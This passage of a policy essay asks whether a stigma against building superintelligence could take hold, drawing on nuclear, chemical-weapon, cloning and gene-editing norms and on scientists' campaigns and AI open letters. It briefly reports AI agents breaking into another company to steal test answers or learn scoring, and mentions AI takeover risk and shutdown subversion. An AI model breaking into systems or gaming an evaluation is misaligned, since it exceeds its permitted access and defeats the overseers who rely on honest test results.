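| Landmines | Yes, for owning them | Yes | Rarely, once buried | For most states | Strong norm, some withdrawals |
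| Cyber operations | No | Rarely | Often disputed | No | Weak norms at best |

How much actors give up by abstaining matches the results best. Five cases are too few to show which property matters most, but the match is a bad sign for a norm against bids for superintelligence, because governments and companies expect to gain so much from winning.

Public attitudes follow a similar order. In January 2023, Allison and colleagues asked 1,046 American adults about hypothetical military strikes, randomly varying the weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the chance of success. Casualties had the largest effect, but the type of weapon also mattered when everything else was equal. Respondents liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon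 even if it was less effective or would kill more people. The exact order is uncertain, since Smetana and colleagues found more aversion to chemical than to nuclear weapons in 2023. Still, people seem to use the category of a weapon as a shortcut for judging the act. Campaigners against bids for superintelligence would have to create such a category, separate from the AI people use every day.

### An illustration with invented numbers

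A simple model illustrates why a vague line can defeat a norm. Suppose an actor gains B by violating the norm and pays S if others condemn it. Condemnation follows only if at least 7 of 10 independent observers judge that a violation occurred, which happens with probability p. The actor abstains if

pS > B.

If each observer recognizes a violation with probability q, then p is the chance of seven or more successes in ten tries:

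p = Σ C(10, k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7, 8, 9, 10.

Let S = 5 and B = 3, in whatever units the actor uses to compare them.

| Chance that each observer recognizes it (q) | Chance of condemnation (p) | Expected cost (pS) | Does the actor abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 4.4 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 1.9 | No |

The norms at the top and bottom of the table have the same penalty and the same temptation, but only the clear one holds. A norm can hold despite some ambiguity, since the actor still abstains when q is 0.8. The break-even q is about 0.68, and below that the expected penalty falls quickly. For the vague norm to hold without becoming clearer, observers would have to raise the penalty, S, from 5 to nearly 8. If the temptation, B, were greater than 5, even perfect recognition (q = 1) would not be enough, which is roughly what happened to the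 rule on submarines.

The model ignores the fact that real observers copy one another. If all ten followed the same source, p would equal q and the vague norm would exactly break even. Allies may also recognize a violation and excuse it, as the United States did with Iraq, so S depends on who the violator is. The model leaves out retaliation and the gradual loss of shock when violations go unpunished. It also assumes that every actor calculates whether to comply, whereas someone who had fully internalized the norm would abstain even if nobody was watching.

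### Where to draw a line for AI

Many AI researchers have asked for "red lines", meaning limits that no developer may cross. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed, among other limits, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026 but let them choose the limits. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 is more specific. It is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but it shows what red lines might look like in law.

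Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the most exact candidate. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is roughly the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. By June 2025 Epoch had counted 33 publicly known models above the threshold, including models from Google, Meta, the French company Mistral and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Campaigners would have to persuade people that something many ordinary firms had already done was now shameful. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would not automatically ban every existing chatbot, so people might keep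 using models that it would be illegal to build again.

An exact threshold also doesn't help observers who can't measure compute. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often has to estimate it. When it inferred compute from test scores and checked the method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It listed another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. Inspectors with access to data centres could measure compute much more accurately, which makes it a sensible trigger for regulation. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that need extra oversight.

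A compute threshold is much less suitable for a taboo. The same number, 10^25, would bring extra duties in Europe and a halt in the United States, and Biometric Update reports that an earlier American bill set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Schelling thought people converged on "no nuclear weapons" without negotiation, but nothing about either number would lead them to do the same.

A compute threshold would also go out of date. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 235 notable models above 10^26 by 2030, with 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one. It concludes that regulators will have to raise their thresholds or deal with many models. But training methods that need less compute are a reason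 to lower them. A regulator can revise a threshold every year, but it is hard to see how a moral prohibition could survive such frequent changes.

AI that automates its own improvement would be a more meaningful line, because many people expect developers to lose control at that step. In a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". A reply in Persuasion to the magazine's earlier essay on a superintelligence treaty objects that such automation is nothing new. Computers have translated people's instructions into programs since the first high-level languages, such as Fortran, and on this view a chatbot that writes code is the end point of the same development.

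The comparison is limited because a Fortran compiler carries out what a programmer has already decided, while an AI that ran its own research would also decide what to try. But the objection is right that there is no obvious starting point. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. The models' share of the work could grow for years without any particular day when people stopped being in charge, and outsiders would see none of it. The Beijing proposal tries to solve this with a yes-or-no test of whether a human approved the change. That is clearer, although a manager who approved every change without reading it would technically comply.

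Specific dangerous capabilities are easier for the public to understand. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar list subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and Casar adds developing biochemical weapons. A norm against AI that helps people make poison could build on the much older taboo that Moon describes. Testers can also check for these capabilities, at least roughly.

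A stigma on capabilities still has two problems. Dangerous skills may also be useful, and the Persuasion reply points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also help to develop a vaccine. And since developers can't reliably predict a new model's capabilities, a company may cross the line by accident. Companies that test thoroughly will have more to report than careless rivals, who will look innocent. Unless every developer had to run the same tests, the stigma would discourage companies from being honest about what they find.

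Superintelligence itself is harder to recognize than any of these specific capabilities. The sponsors' press release defines it partly as AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, while their one-page summary says "match or exceed" across "a broad range". Someone could argue that existing chatbots meet the looser definition. The Persuasion reply argues that the whole comparison is hopeless, because intelligence is a subjective judgement like beauty, and a machine that passes the bar exam may be no good as a lawyer. This goes too far, because people can compare a machine and a lawyer on real legal work. But experts would need many such comparisons before they agreed about "most domains", and a developer could dispute each one.

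Declared intent avoids the problem of measurement. When a company announces that it is building superintelligence, the announcement is public and everyone knows who made it. But the company can stop saying so and keep building it. Such statements are even weaker evidence of intent now that American agencies must call all AI "Super Intelligence", because a firm could use the term merely to match the language of its government customers.

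Intent can still be part of a workable rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals unless they are intended for permitted purposes, so chlorine is legal in a waterworks but illegal in a bomb. Investigators can infer the purpose from the bomb casing, whereas a data centre looks much the same whatever its owner hopes to build. Even so, campaigners would achieve something by making companies deny that they wanted superintelligence. Price thought Syria helped the taboo when it denied using gas, because it was conceding that no legitimate government would do so.

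### One forbidden act in a common technology

A norm can forbid one use of a technology and allow the rest. Biologists routinely clone genes, cells and animals, but there is no confirmed case of anyone cloning a person. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. That November, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration that countries should not permit the reproductive cloning of human beings. Britain still allowed licensed scientists to clone human embryos for research, as long as nobody implanted one in a womb. The prohibition held even though scientists could do almost everything short of the forbidden act.

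Human cloning is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is too common for any part of it to be stigmatized. It is weaker evidence that a norm can hold when people must give up something valuable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so cloning a person would have been dangerous as well as shocking. No country expected a military advantage from cloning, and most people who wanted children had other ways to have them. In the model's terms, B was so small that even a moderate S was enough.

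Governments and companies that believe in superintelligence expect a far larger gain. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that armies could replace chemical weapons with conventional ones, while those who hold back on AI have no substitute and fall irreversibly behind. This argument is more persuasive about AI in general than about superintelligence, because existing models and specialized systems could provide some of what people want from a superintelligence, such as new medicines, though not the military dominance that some governments hope for or fear.

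The closest equivalent to implanting a cloned embryo might be starting a training run in which an AI system designs its own successor and no human has to approve the design. Like an implantation, this would happen on a specific date and a specific person would authorize it. A norm against it would leave chatbots and most research alone. But unlike a cloned baby, which would eventually be hard to hide, a training run can stay secret inside a company, so the public would depend on inspectors or whistleblowers to find out about it.

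### Prestige

Dasdan also claims that chemical weapons bring disgrace and nuclear weapons bring a mixture of stigma and prestige, while leadership in AI brings prestige, so restraint looks like weakness. The claim comes from a preliminary working paper that contains no measurements of reputation, but it plausibly describes how governments and investors treat leading AI companies. There are exceptions, including the current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill.

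If Dasdan is right, a clearer line could do harm. In the model, S would be negative, because observers would reward the act instead of condemning it. The more easily they recognized that a company had pulled ahead, the more it would gain. Campaigners would have to change what people admire before a clear line could help them.

Nuclear testing shows that an act a country was once proud of can come to be widely condemned. President de Gaulle greeted France's first nuclear test in 1960 as a national triumph. When France resumed testing in the Pacific in 1995, it faced worldwide protests and boycotts of French wine. France ended the tests in early 1996, but by then it had a complete arsenal and enough data to maintain it without further tests.

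## Scientists who campaign for restraint

France's last nuclear tests met worldwide protests partly because scientists had spent decades telling the public about radioactive fallout. Scientists can often see a danger years before governments or voters do, so they are natural norm entrepreneurs, but people don't always listen to them. In a 1992 article on what he called "epistemic communities", the political scientist Peter Haas argued that networks of experts influence policy mainly when governments are unsure what to do and the experts agree among themselves. In the summer of 1945, the US government was sure what to do with the atomic bomb, and the scientists disagreed about it.

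### Chicago, 1945

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project. Its seven authors, led by the physicist James Franck, finished it on 11 June, five weeks before the first nuclear test. They asked the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. Instead, they wanted the government to explode one in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations, and to offer to renounce the weapon under international supervision. They would have accepted a later attack on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved.

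Franck and colleagues argued much more from American security than from concern for Japanese lives. Foreign physicists already understood the basic science, so secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, and the country could not corner the world's uranium. Having more bombs than a rival would not help either, because a surprise attack could still destroy America's crowded cities. Only an international agreement could protect those cities, they argued, and other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. If agreement was impossible, the United States should put off even a demonstration, to extend its lead before the race began.

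The Franck Report predicted the arms race well. It said the race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The report was less accurate about public opinion. It said Americans who understood the bomb's effects probably would not support using it first, but most Americans approved of the bombings.

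The report did not change the decision. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Franck took it to Washington on 12 June, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. The government's Scientific Panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, disagreed with the report. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the panel concluded that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender. The panel added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems, which weakened the Chicago group's claim to be heard.

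Leo Szilard, who helped write the report, then tried a petition. His first version asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago, and Szilard rewrote it to broaden its support, according to Atomic Archive's notes on *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed, from division directors to research assistants. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*.

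Szilard recalled, in a passage quoted in an Indiana University article, that he knew he could not dissuade the government from bombing Japanese cities but wanted scientists to go on record against it on moral grounds. In a cover letter to colleagues at other sites, he pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and that scientists on the project would have less excuse for staying silent. Signing carried some risk. Officials later kept lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers from the lists' contents that they were meant for retaliation.

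The laboratory's scientists were divided, so even a president who had seen all the evidence would not have found the profession united against bombing Hiroshima. On 12 July the laboratory's managers polled 150 of the scientists. Fifteen percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, and 13 percent opposed any military use in that war. The largest group, 46 percent, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, though that term could have meant almost anything.

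The scientists did better after the war, when they could speak in public. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge instead. The scientists had won the dispute over who would control the bomb, but the act did not settle whether the country should have one.

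### From the manifesto to the test ban

The philosopher Bertrand Russell released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it a week before his death. The manifesto asked governments to acknowledge that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle disputes peacefully, and it invited scientists to meet and assess the danger. Ten of the eleven signatories had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. They included a French communist and a physicist working in Poland, which made the manifesto harder to dismiss as propaganda for either side.

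No government changed course because of the manifesto, but the scientists did meet. Twenty-two people from ten countries, including three from the Soviet Union, gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. The Pugwash conferences that followed were private, so participants could explore ideas that their governments had not approved. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground tests, and Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. But the two governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests. Pugwash clearly carried ideas between the two sides, but it is much harder to show that it changed either side's goals.

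Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had signed the manifesto, ran a much larger campaign with a narrower demand. He asked for an immediate international agreement to stop nuclear tests, as a first step towards disarmament. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition with more than 9,000 scientists' signatures from over forty countries, and the total eventually passed 11,000. Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, opposed him in print and on television, and compared the risk from worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight. A Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling in 1960 and demanded the names of people who had collected signatures, but he refused to give them.

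Meanwhile, other scientists were working to measure the harm. From the end of 1958, a group in St Louis asked parents for their children's baby teeth and tested them for strontium-90. By 1961 the group had reported that children born later in the 1950s had more of it in their teeth. Parents could understand this finding even if they could not judge a dispute between Pauling and Teller.

Pauling got most of what he asked for, but his petition was one cause among several. In August 1958, official experts from East and West reported that a network of stations could detect most tests. The next day, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 then made both superpowers keener on an agreement. Pauling's petition helped make testing unpopular, and scientists inside government gave leaders a practical way to stop. The 1963 ban was only partial, and both superpowers carried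 out more tests after it than before.

### Statements about AI

The first well-known appeal about advanced AI appeared in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk founded an AI company of his own that year. The one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war followed in May. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, perhaps because it contained no specific demands. The statement made the danger a respectable subject for governments but did not attach any stigma to developing AI.

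The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, is far more demanding. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 collected by another campaign group. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Trump ally Steve Bannon among the first signatories. The Future of Life Institute also lists Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

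The first condition reverses the usual burden of proof. Disagreement among experts normally weakens a warning, but under this rule it would keep the ban in place. Tannenwald looked for a similar reversal when she asked which side in government had to justify itself. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether a consensus existed.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a much milder request. They said that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" progress. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the employees did not ask any company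 to slow down yet. The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 in early August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

In September Hinton and Bengio co-wrote a paper on the same danger with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper had more than twenty authors and described tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Company leaders and their critics had signed brief statements together before, but this paper made a technical argument.

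Jacob Coxon, who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* while training models at Anthropic, went further and resigned on 8 September after three years of similar work there and at OpenAI. In a post on X, reproduced in The Indian Express' *'Gambling with our lives'*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger stayed in his job leading alignment research at Anthropic, though he publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

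Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon's posts had more than 125 million views. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. He objected mainly to the race itself and what it would push companies to do. He proposed coordination between companies, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable.

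### Timing, unity and access

AI scientists are warning earlier than Franck and Szilard did. The Chicago scientists wrote in secret, weeks before the bomb was ready, while AI scientists are warning in public about a system nobody has built. This gives governments more time, but it also means the warnings rest on forecasts. Pauling could point to an isotope in milk, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, had to offer probabilities when he lectured in Toronto in November 2026. He said that an AI takeover would be roughly a coin flip if laboratories built as fast as they could, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 percent over three years. The estimates may be consistent, since the higher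 one assumes that nobody intervenes, but neither is a measurement. If campaigners name a date and nothing happens by then, people may stop believing them.

The profession is divided, though perhaps less so than in 1945. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. *Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence of agreement than its famous names suggest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, passes on an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, against 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The estimate used LinkedIn's staff numbers, which include many people who don't do research. Of the first 1,134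 signatories, 267 were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (2026).

Some of them may have feared for their careers. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Unlike Szilard, they did not face the Espionage Act. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were endorsing *Pacing the Frontier*, so their employees could sign it without defying them.

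AI scientists also have much better access to power. Franck could not get past Stimson's aide, whereas Hinton told reporters in November that he would repeat Christiano's warning to a group of government leaders that Friday. But appeals tend to get milder as campaigners seek more influential support. Szilard dropped his call for an absolute ban and gained eleven signatures. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accuses *Pacing the Frontier* of "softpedaling" because it uses phrases such as "emerging risks" for possible extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that it is deliberately vague but thinks this was right, because a blunter text would have lost the most important signatories. He is probably right about the signatures, but Soares has the better case if the aim is stigma, because a phrase as vague as "emerging risks" won't horrify readers.

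### Building what they warn of

Many people find it hard to take warnings about AI seriously from those still building it. They suspect that companies exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors, or want regulation that would keep out smaller rivals. Coxon is a useful witness because he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, and he insists that the fear "is not a marketing stunt". He says that executives are more frightened in private than they admit to the press.

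The usual reply is that the scientists of 1945 had also helped build the bomb. The Franck Report anticipated the complaint that it was strange for people who had started work on the bomb to object to its use. It answered that they had feared Germany would get one first. According to Coxon, Anthropic's leaders reason similarly, believing that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore do it themselves.

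This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but the two groups were asking for different kinds of restraint.

| Appeal | What it opposed | Who would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report and Szilard petition | Atomic attack on Japan without warning | The US government |
| Pauling petition | Nuclear tests | The governments that tested |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Building superintelligence | AI developers, including some signatories' employers |
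| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |

The Chicago scientists had largely finished their work and were asking someone else not to use it. An AI researcher who condemned bids for superintelligence might be condemning his own job. Perhaps for that reason, few of the employees who commented on *Pacing the Frontier* criticized their own companies. Many wrote about risks or the need to prepare, and some blamed competition rather than any particular company. But one Google employee worried that his own company was making a catastrophe more likely, and an Anthropic manager called the industry's project "insane and suicidal".

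Joseph Rotblat is the closest nuclear parallel to Coxon. A Polish physicist at Los Alamos, he left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Almost everyone else stayed, including those who had joined only because of Germany. Rotblat had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure had no effect at the time. He later signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and ran Pugwash for many years, and he and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their work. AI researchers who joined a company to keep a worse rival from winning have no equivalent point at which their reason for staying disappears, because there is always another rival.

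### Scientists who reject the warning

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but in 2023 he called the idea that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world and will not lead to human-level intelligence. He also thinks people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, which humans got from evolution and machines need not have. In his view, engineers could give future systems safe objectives, just as they made jet engines reliable by improving them over decades.

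LeCun may be right that AI will not want power for its own sake, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need that desire. They broke into another company because of a test, either to steal the answers, as Nolan reports, or to learn how it was scored, as METR concluded. LeCun's argument about language models gives more reason to expect delay than to feel safe, since he is trying to build more capable machines by other methods.

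Other critics think the warnings misplace the blame. When the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for a critical paper on large language models, replied that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. Their criticism gives campaigners identifiable victims and culprits, which the extinction statement does not, but it leaves open whether superintelligence is safe.

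A norm can take hold even when a prominent scientist dissents. Teller never accepted that fallout was a serious danger, and the test ban happened anyway. But he and Pauling agreed that fallout existed and disagreed about how much harm it did, so better measurements could narrow the gap. LeCun and Hinton disagree about a machine that doesn't exist, so they can't measure its effects. A government that wants to keep pursuing superintelligence can find an eminent scientist to support it.

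### Who uses the warnings

Scientists' warnings about AI have already given politicians arguments and vocabulary. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged companies to work together to "pace the frontier". Amodei has since written two essays titled with that phrase, and Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that the second sets out what legislation should contain. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Sanders cited Hinton, and Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded a ban on superintelligence and asked how many more scientists would have to warn Congress. The organizations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, include teachers' and actors' unions and religious groups, which can reach people who will never read a statement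 by computer scientists.

The nuclear record suggests that scientists usually matter by supplying reasons, which other people must then turn into disapproval. The Franck Report was right about the arms race but had no effect on the bombing. Pauling had an effect because parents were already frightened and governments were looking for a way out.

Even so, the choice of reasons affects what people learn to disapprove of. "Pacing" concerns speed, so a company that slowed down for a year and then built superintelligence would have complied in full. The 2025 statement comes closer to creating a stigma because it treats building superintelligence as forbidden until someone shows that it is safe. Coxon came closer still when he accused two companies by name. But none of the four AI statements contains a call for researchers to refuse the work, or to think less of colleagues who continue it.

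## Professional punishment after the He Jiankui affair

Biologists have gone much further than AI researchers in condemning a colleague. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had produced the first gene-edited babies, and within days most of his profession had disowned him. A profession can enforce a norm because its members depend on one another for jobs, publication, grants and respect, and can withhold them. Governments can add fines and prison. He Jiankui faced nearly all of these penalties, so his case is a good guide to which of them an AI researcher would have reason to fear.

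### The experiment and the rules

In 2017 He Jiankui began recruiting couples in which the husband had HIV, and he eventually recruited eight. He edited their IVF embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells. Changes to an embryo can pass to later generations, unlike changes made by gene therapy on a patient's body. He Jiankui wanted to protect the children from catching HIV later in life. Clinics can prevent infection from the father at conception by washing the virus out of sperm, as Cohen (2019) explains in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*. One woman gave birth to twin girls in October 2018, and another later had a third edited baby. By He Jiankui's own account, one of the twins lacked the full edit and would not be protected.

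China already had ethics committees, a law against practising medicine without a licence and a 2003 guideline that prohibited this kind of experiment. But *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that the guideline specified no charge or sentence for breaking it. Scientists also largely agreed that it was too early to make edited babies. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to do so until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

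The norm ruled out heritable genome editing only for the time being, which left room for argument about when it would become acceptable. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. The bioethicist Alta Charo, a member of that committee, asked He Jiankui at a summit in Hong Kong whether he understood the principles, and he replied that he had complied with all of them.

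The historian Benjamin Hurlbut blames scientific leaders for failing to draw a clear enough line. Charo doubts that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui. She is probably right about him, since a court later found that he had forged his ethics documents, which suggests he expected to fail an honest review. But Hurlbut's complaint still matters, because the next person may be more scrupulous and sincerely believe that the criteria have been met.

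### Five kinds of punishment

The first punishment was public shaming. After the news broke on 25 November 2018, more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement that called the work "crazy", and commentators called He Jiankui China's Frankenstein. When he presented his data in Hong Kong on 28 November, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore denounced the experiment in front of the audience.

His university in Shenzhen said it had known nothing about the project and dismissed him in January 2019. He also lost the leadership of a biotechnology company he had founded.

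*Nature* and *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, both refused to publish He's paper. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) reports that *Nature* initially thought the paper worth sending to reviewers. Its editors cancelled the review on 26 November, reportedly because the university had disavowed the work. *JAMA* asked eleven experts to review a version and then rejected it, according to one of them, the geneticist George Church. But Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist who had read the manuscript, wanted it made public because he thought the data showed that the editing had gone wrong.

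Funders refused money mostly as a precaution against imitators. Zou and colleagues report that China's main public research fund now gives no money for heritable genome editing.

Criminal punishment was the slowest and harshest kind. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). He was also banned for life from reproductive medicine, according to MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies*. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that one collaborator received a two-year sentence and another a suspended sentence of eighteen months. China had no specific law against editing babies, so the court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally. Legislators created a specific offence a year later.

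The punishments came after the babies had been conceived, so they could only deter other people. Someone who knew about the experiment would have had to speak up to stop it.

### The colleagues who knew

Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what his client was doing. Some objected strongly. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician, spent at least half an hour telling He Jiankui why it was wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018) reports that Porteus also urged him to talk to senior colleagues in China. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello warned him that he was risking a child's health and asked not to be told any more about it, but stayed on as an adviser to He Jiankui's company (Choi and Marchione, *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing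 Babies*, 2019).

The Stanford law professor Hank Greely (2019) thinks the American scientists who knew should have told someone, and points out that none did. Greely attributes their silence partly to a dislike of "snitching" learned in childhood, and partly to confidentiality conventions that let scientists discuss unfinished work freely. It also wasn't clear whom they should have told. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*.

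Most of the scientists who knew and stayed silent faced few professional consequences. Stanford cleared its three researchers without releasing any details. Rice University investigated Michael Deem, He Jiankui's former doctoral supervisor, who had attended a meeting where couples considered whether to take part. According to Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Deem has since left Rice. He denies through his lawyers that he regularly received data about the research subjects. The norm was strong enough for scientists to object in private, but it did not require them to report what they knew.

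A more recent Chinese scandal suggests that this gap remains. A girl in Shanghai died after an experimental gene-editing treatment meant to change only her own cells, not those of any descendants. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* that the hospital's ethics board concluded her death was "definitely related" to the treatment, but the penalties were minor and neither the doctors nor their institutions made the outcome public. In November 2026, months after journalists had exposed the case, the authorities fired the two lead researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial*. Unlike He Jiankui, who was an outsider at a new university, these researchers were established scientists at a prestigious one, and they faced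 severe punishment only after the press had found out.

### Whether the norm held

The norm has held, as measured by births. He Jiankui is still the only researcher known to have implanted edited embryos, and no country allows it. But the norm is only part of the reason, because editing is still risky and most couples with a genetic disease can use IVF and screening to choose an unaffected embryo.

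He Jiankui himself was only partly shut out of science. After he left prison in 2022, he set up a laboratory in Beijing to work on gene therapy, and a private university in Wuhan hired him for a time. Hong Kong granted him a visa in 2023 and then revoked it. By 2024 he said he was editing human embryos again, but only discarded ones, for research.

Since 2025 several American companies have openly pursued what he did in secret. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes how they have fared:

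- Preventive, in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million from investors who include Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.
- Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025 because it could not raise enough money.
- Manhattan Genomics broke up after a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in March 2026.
- Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening for $9,999, is paying for editing research at Columbia University and hopes to offer editing eventually.

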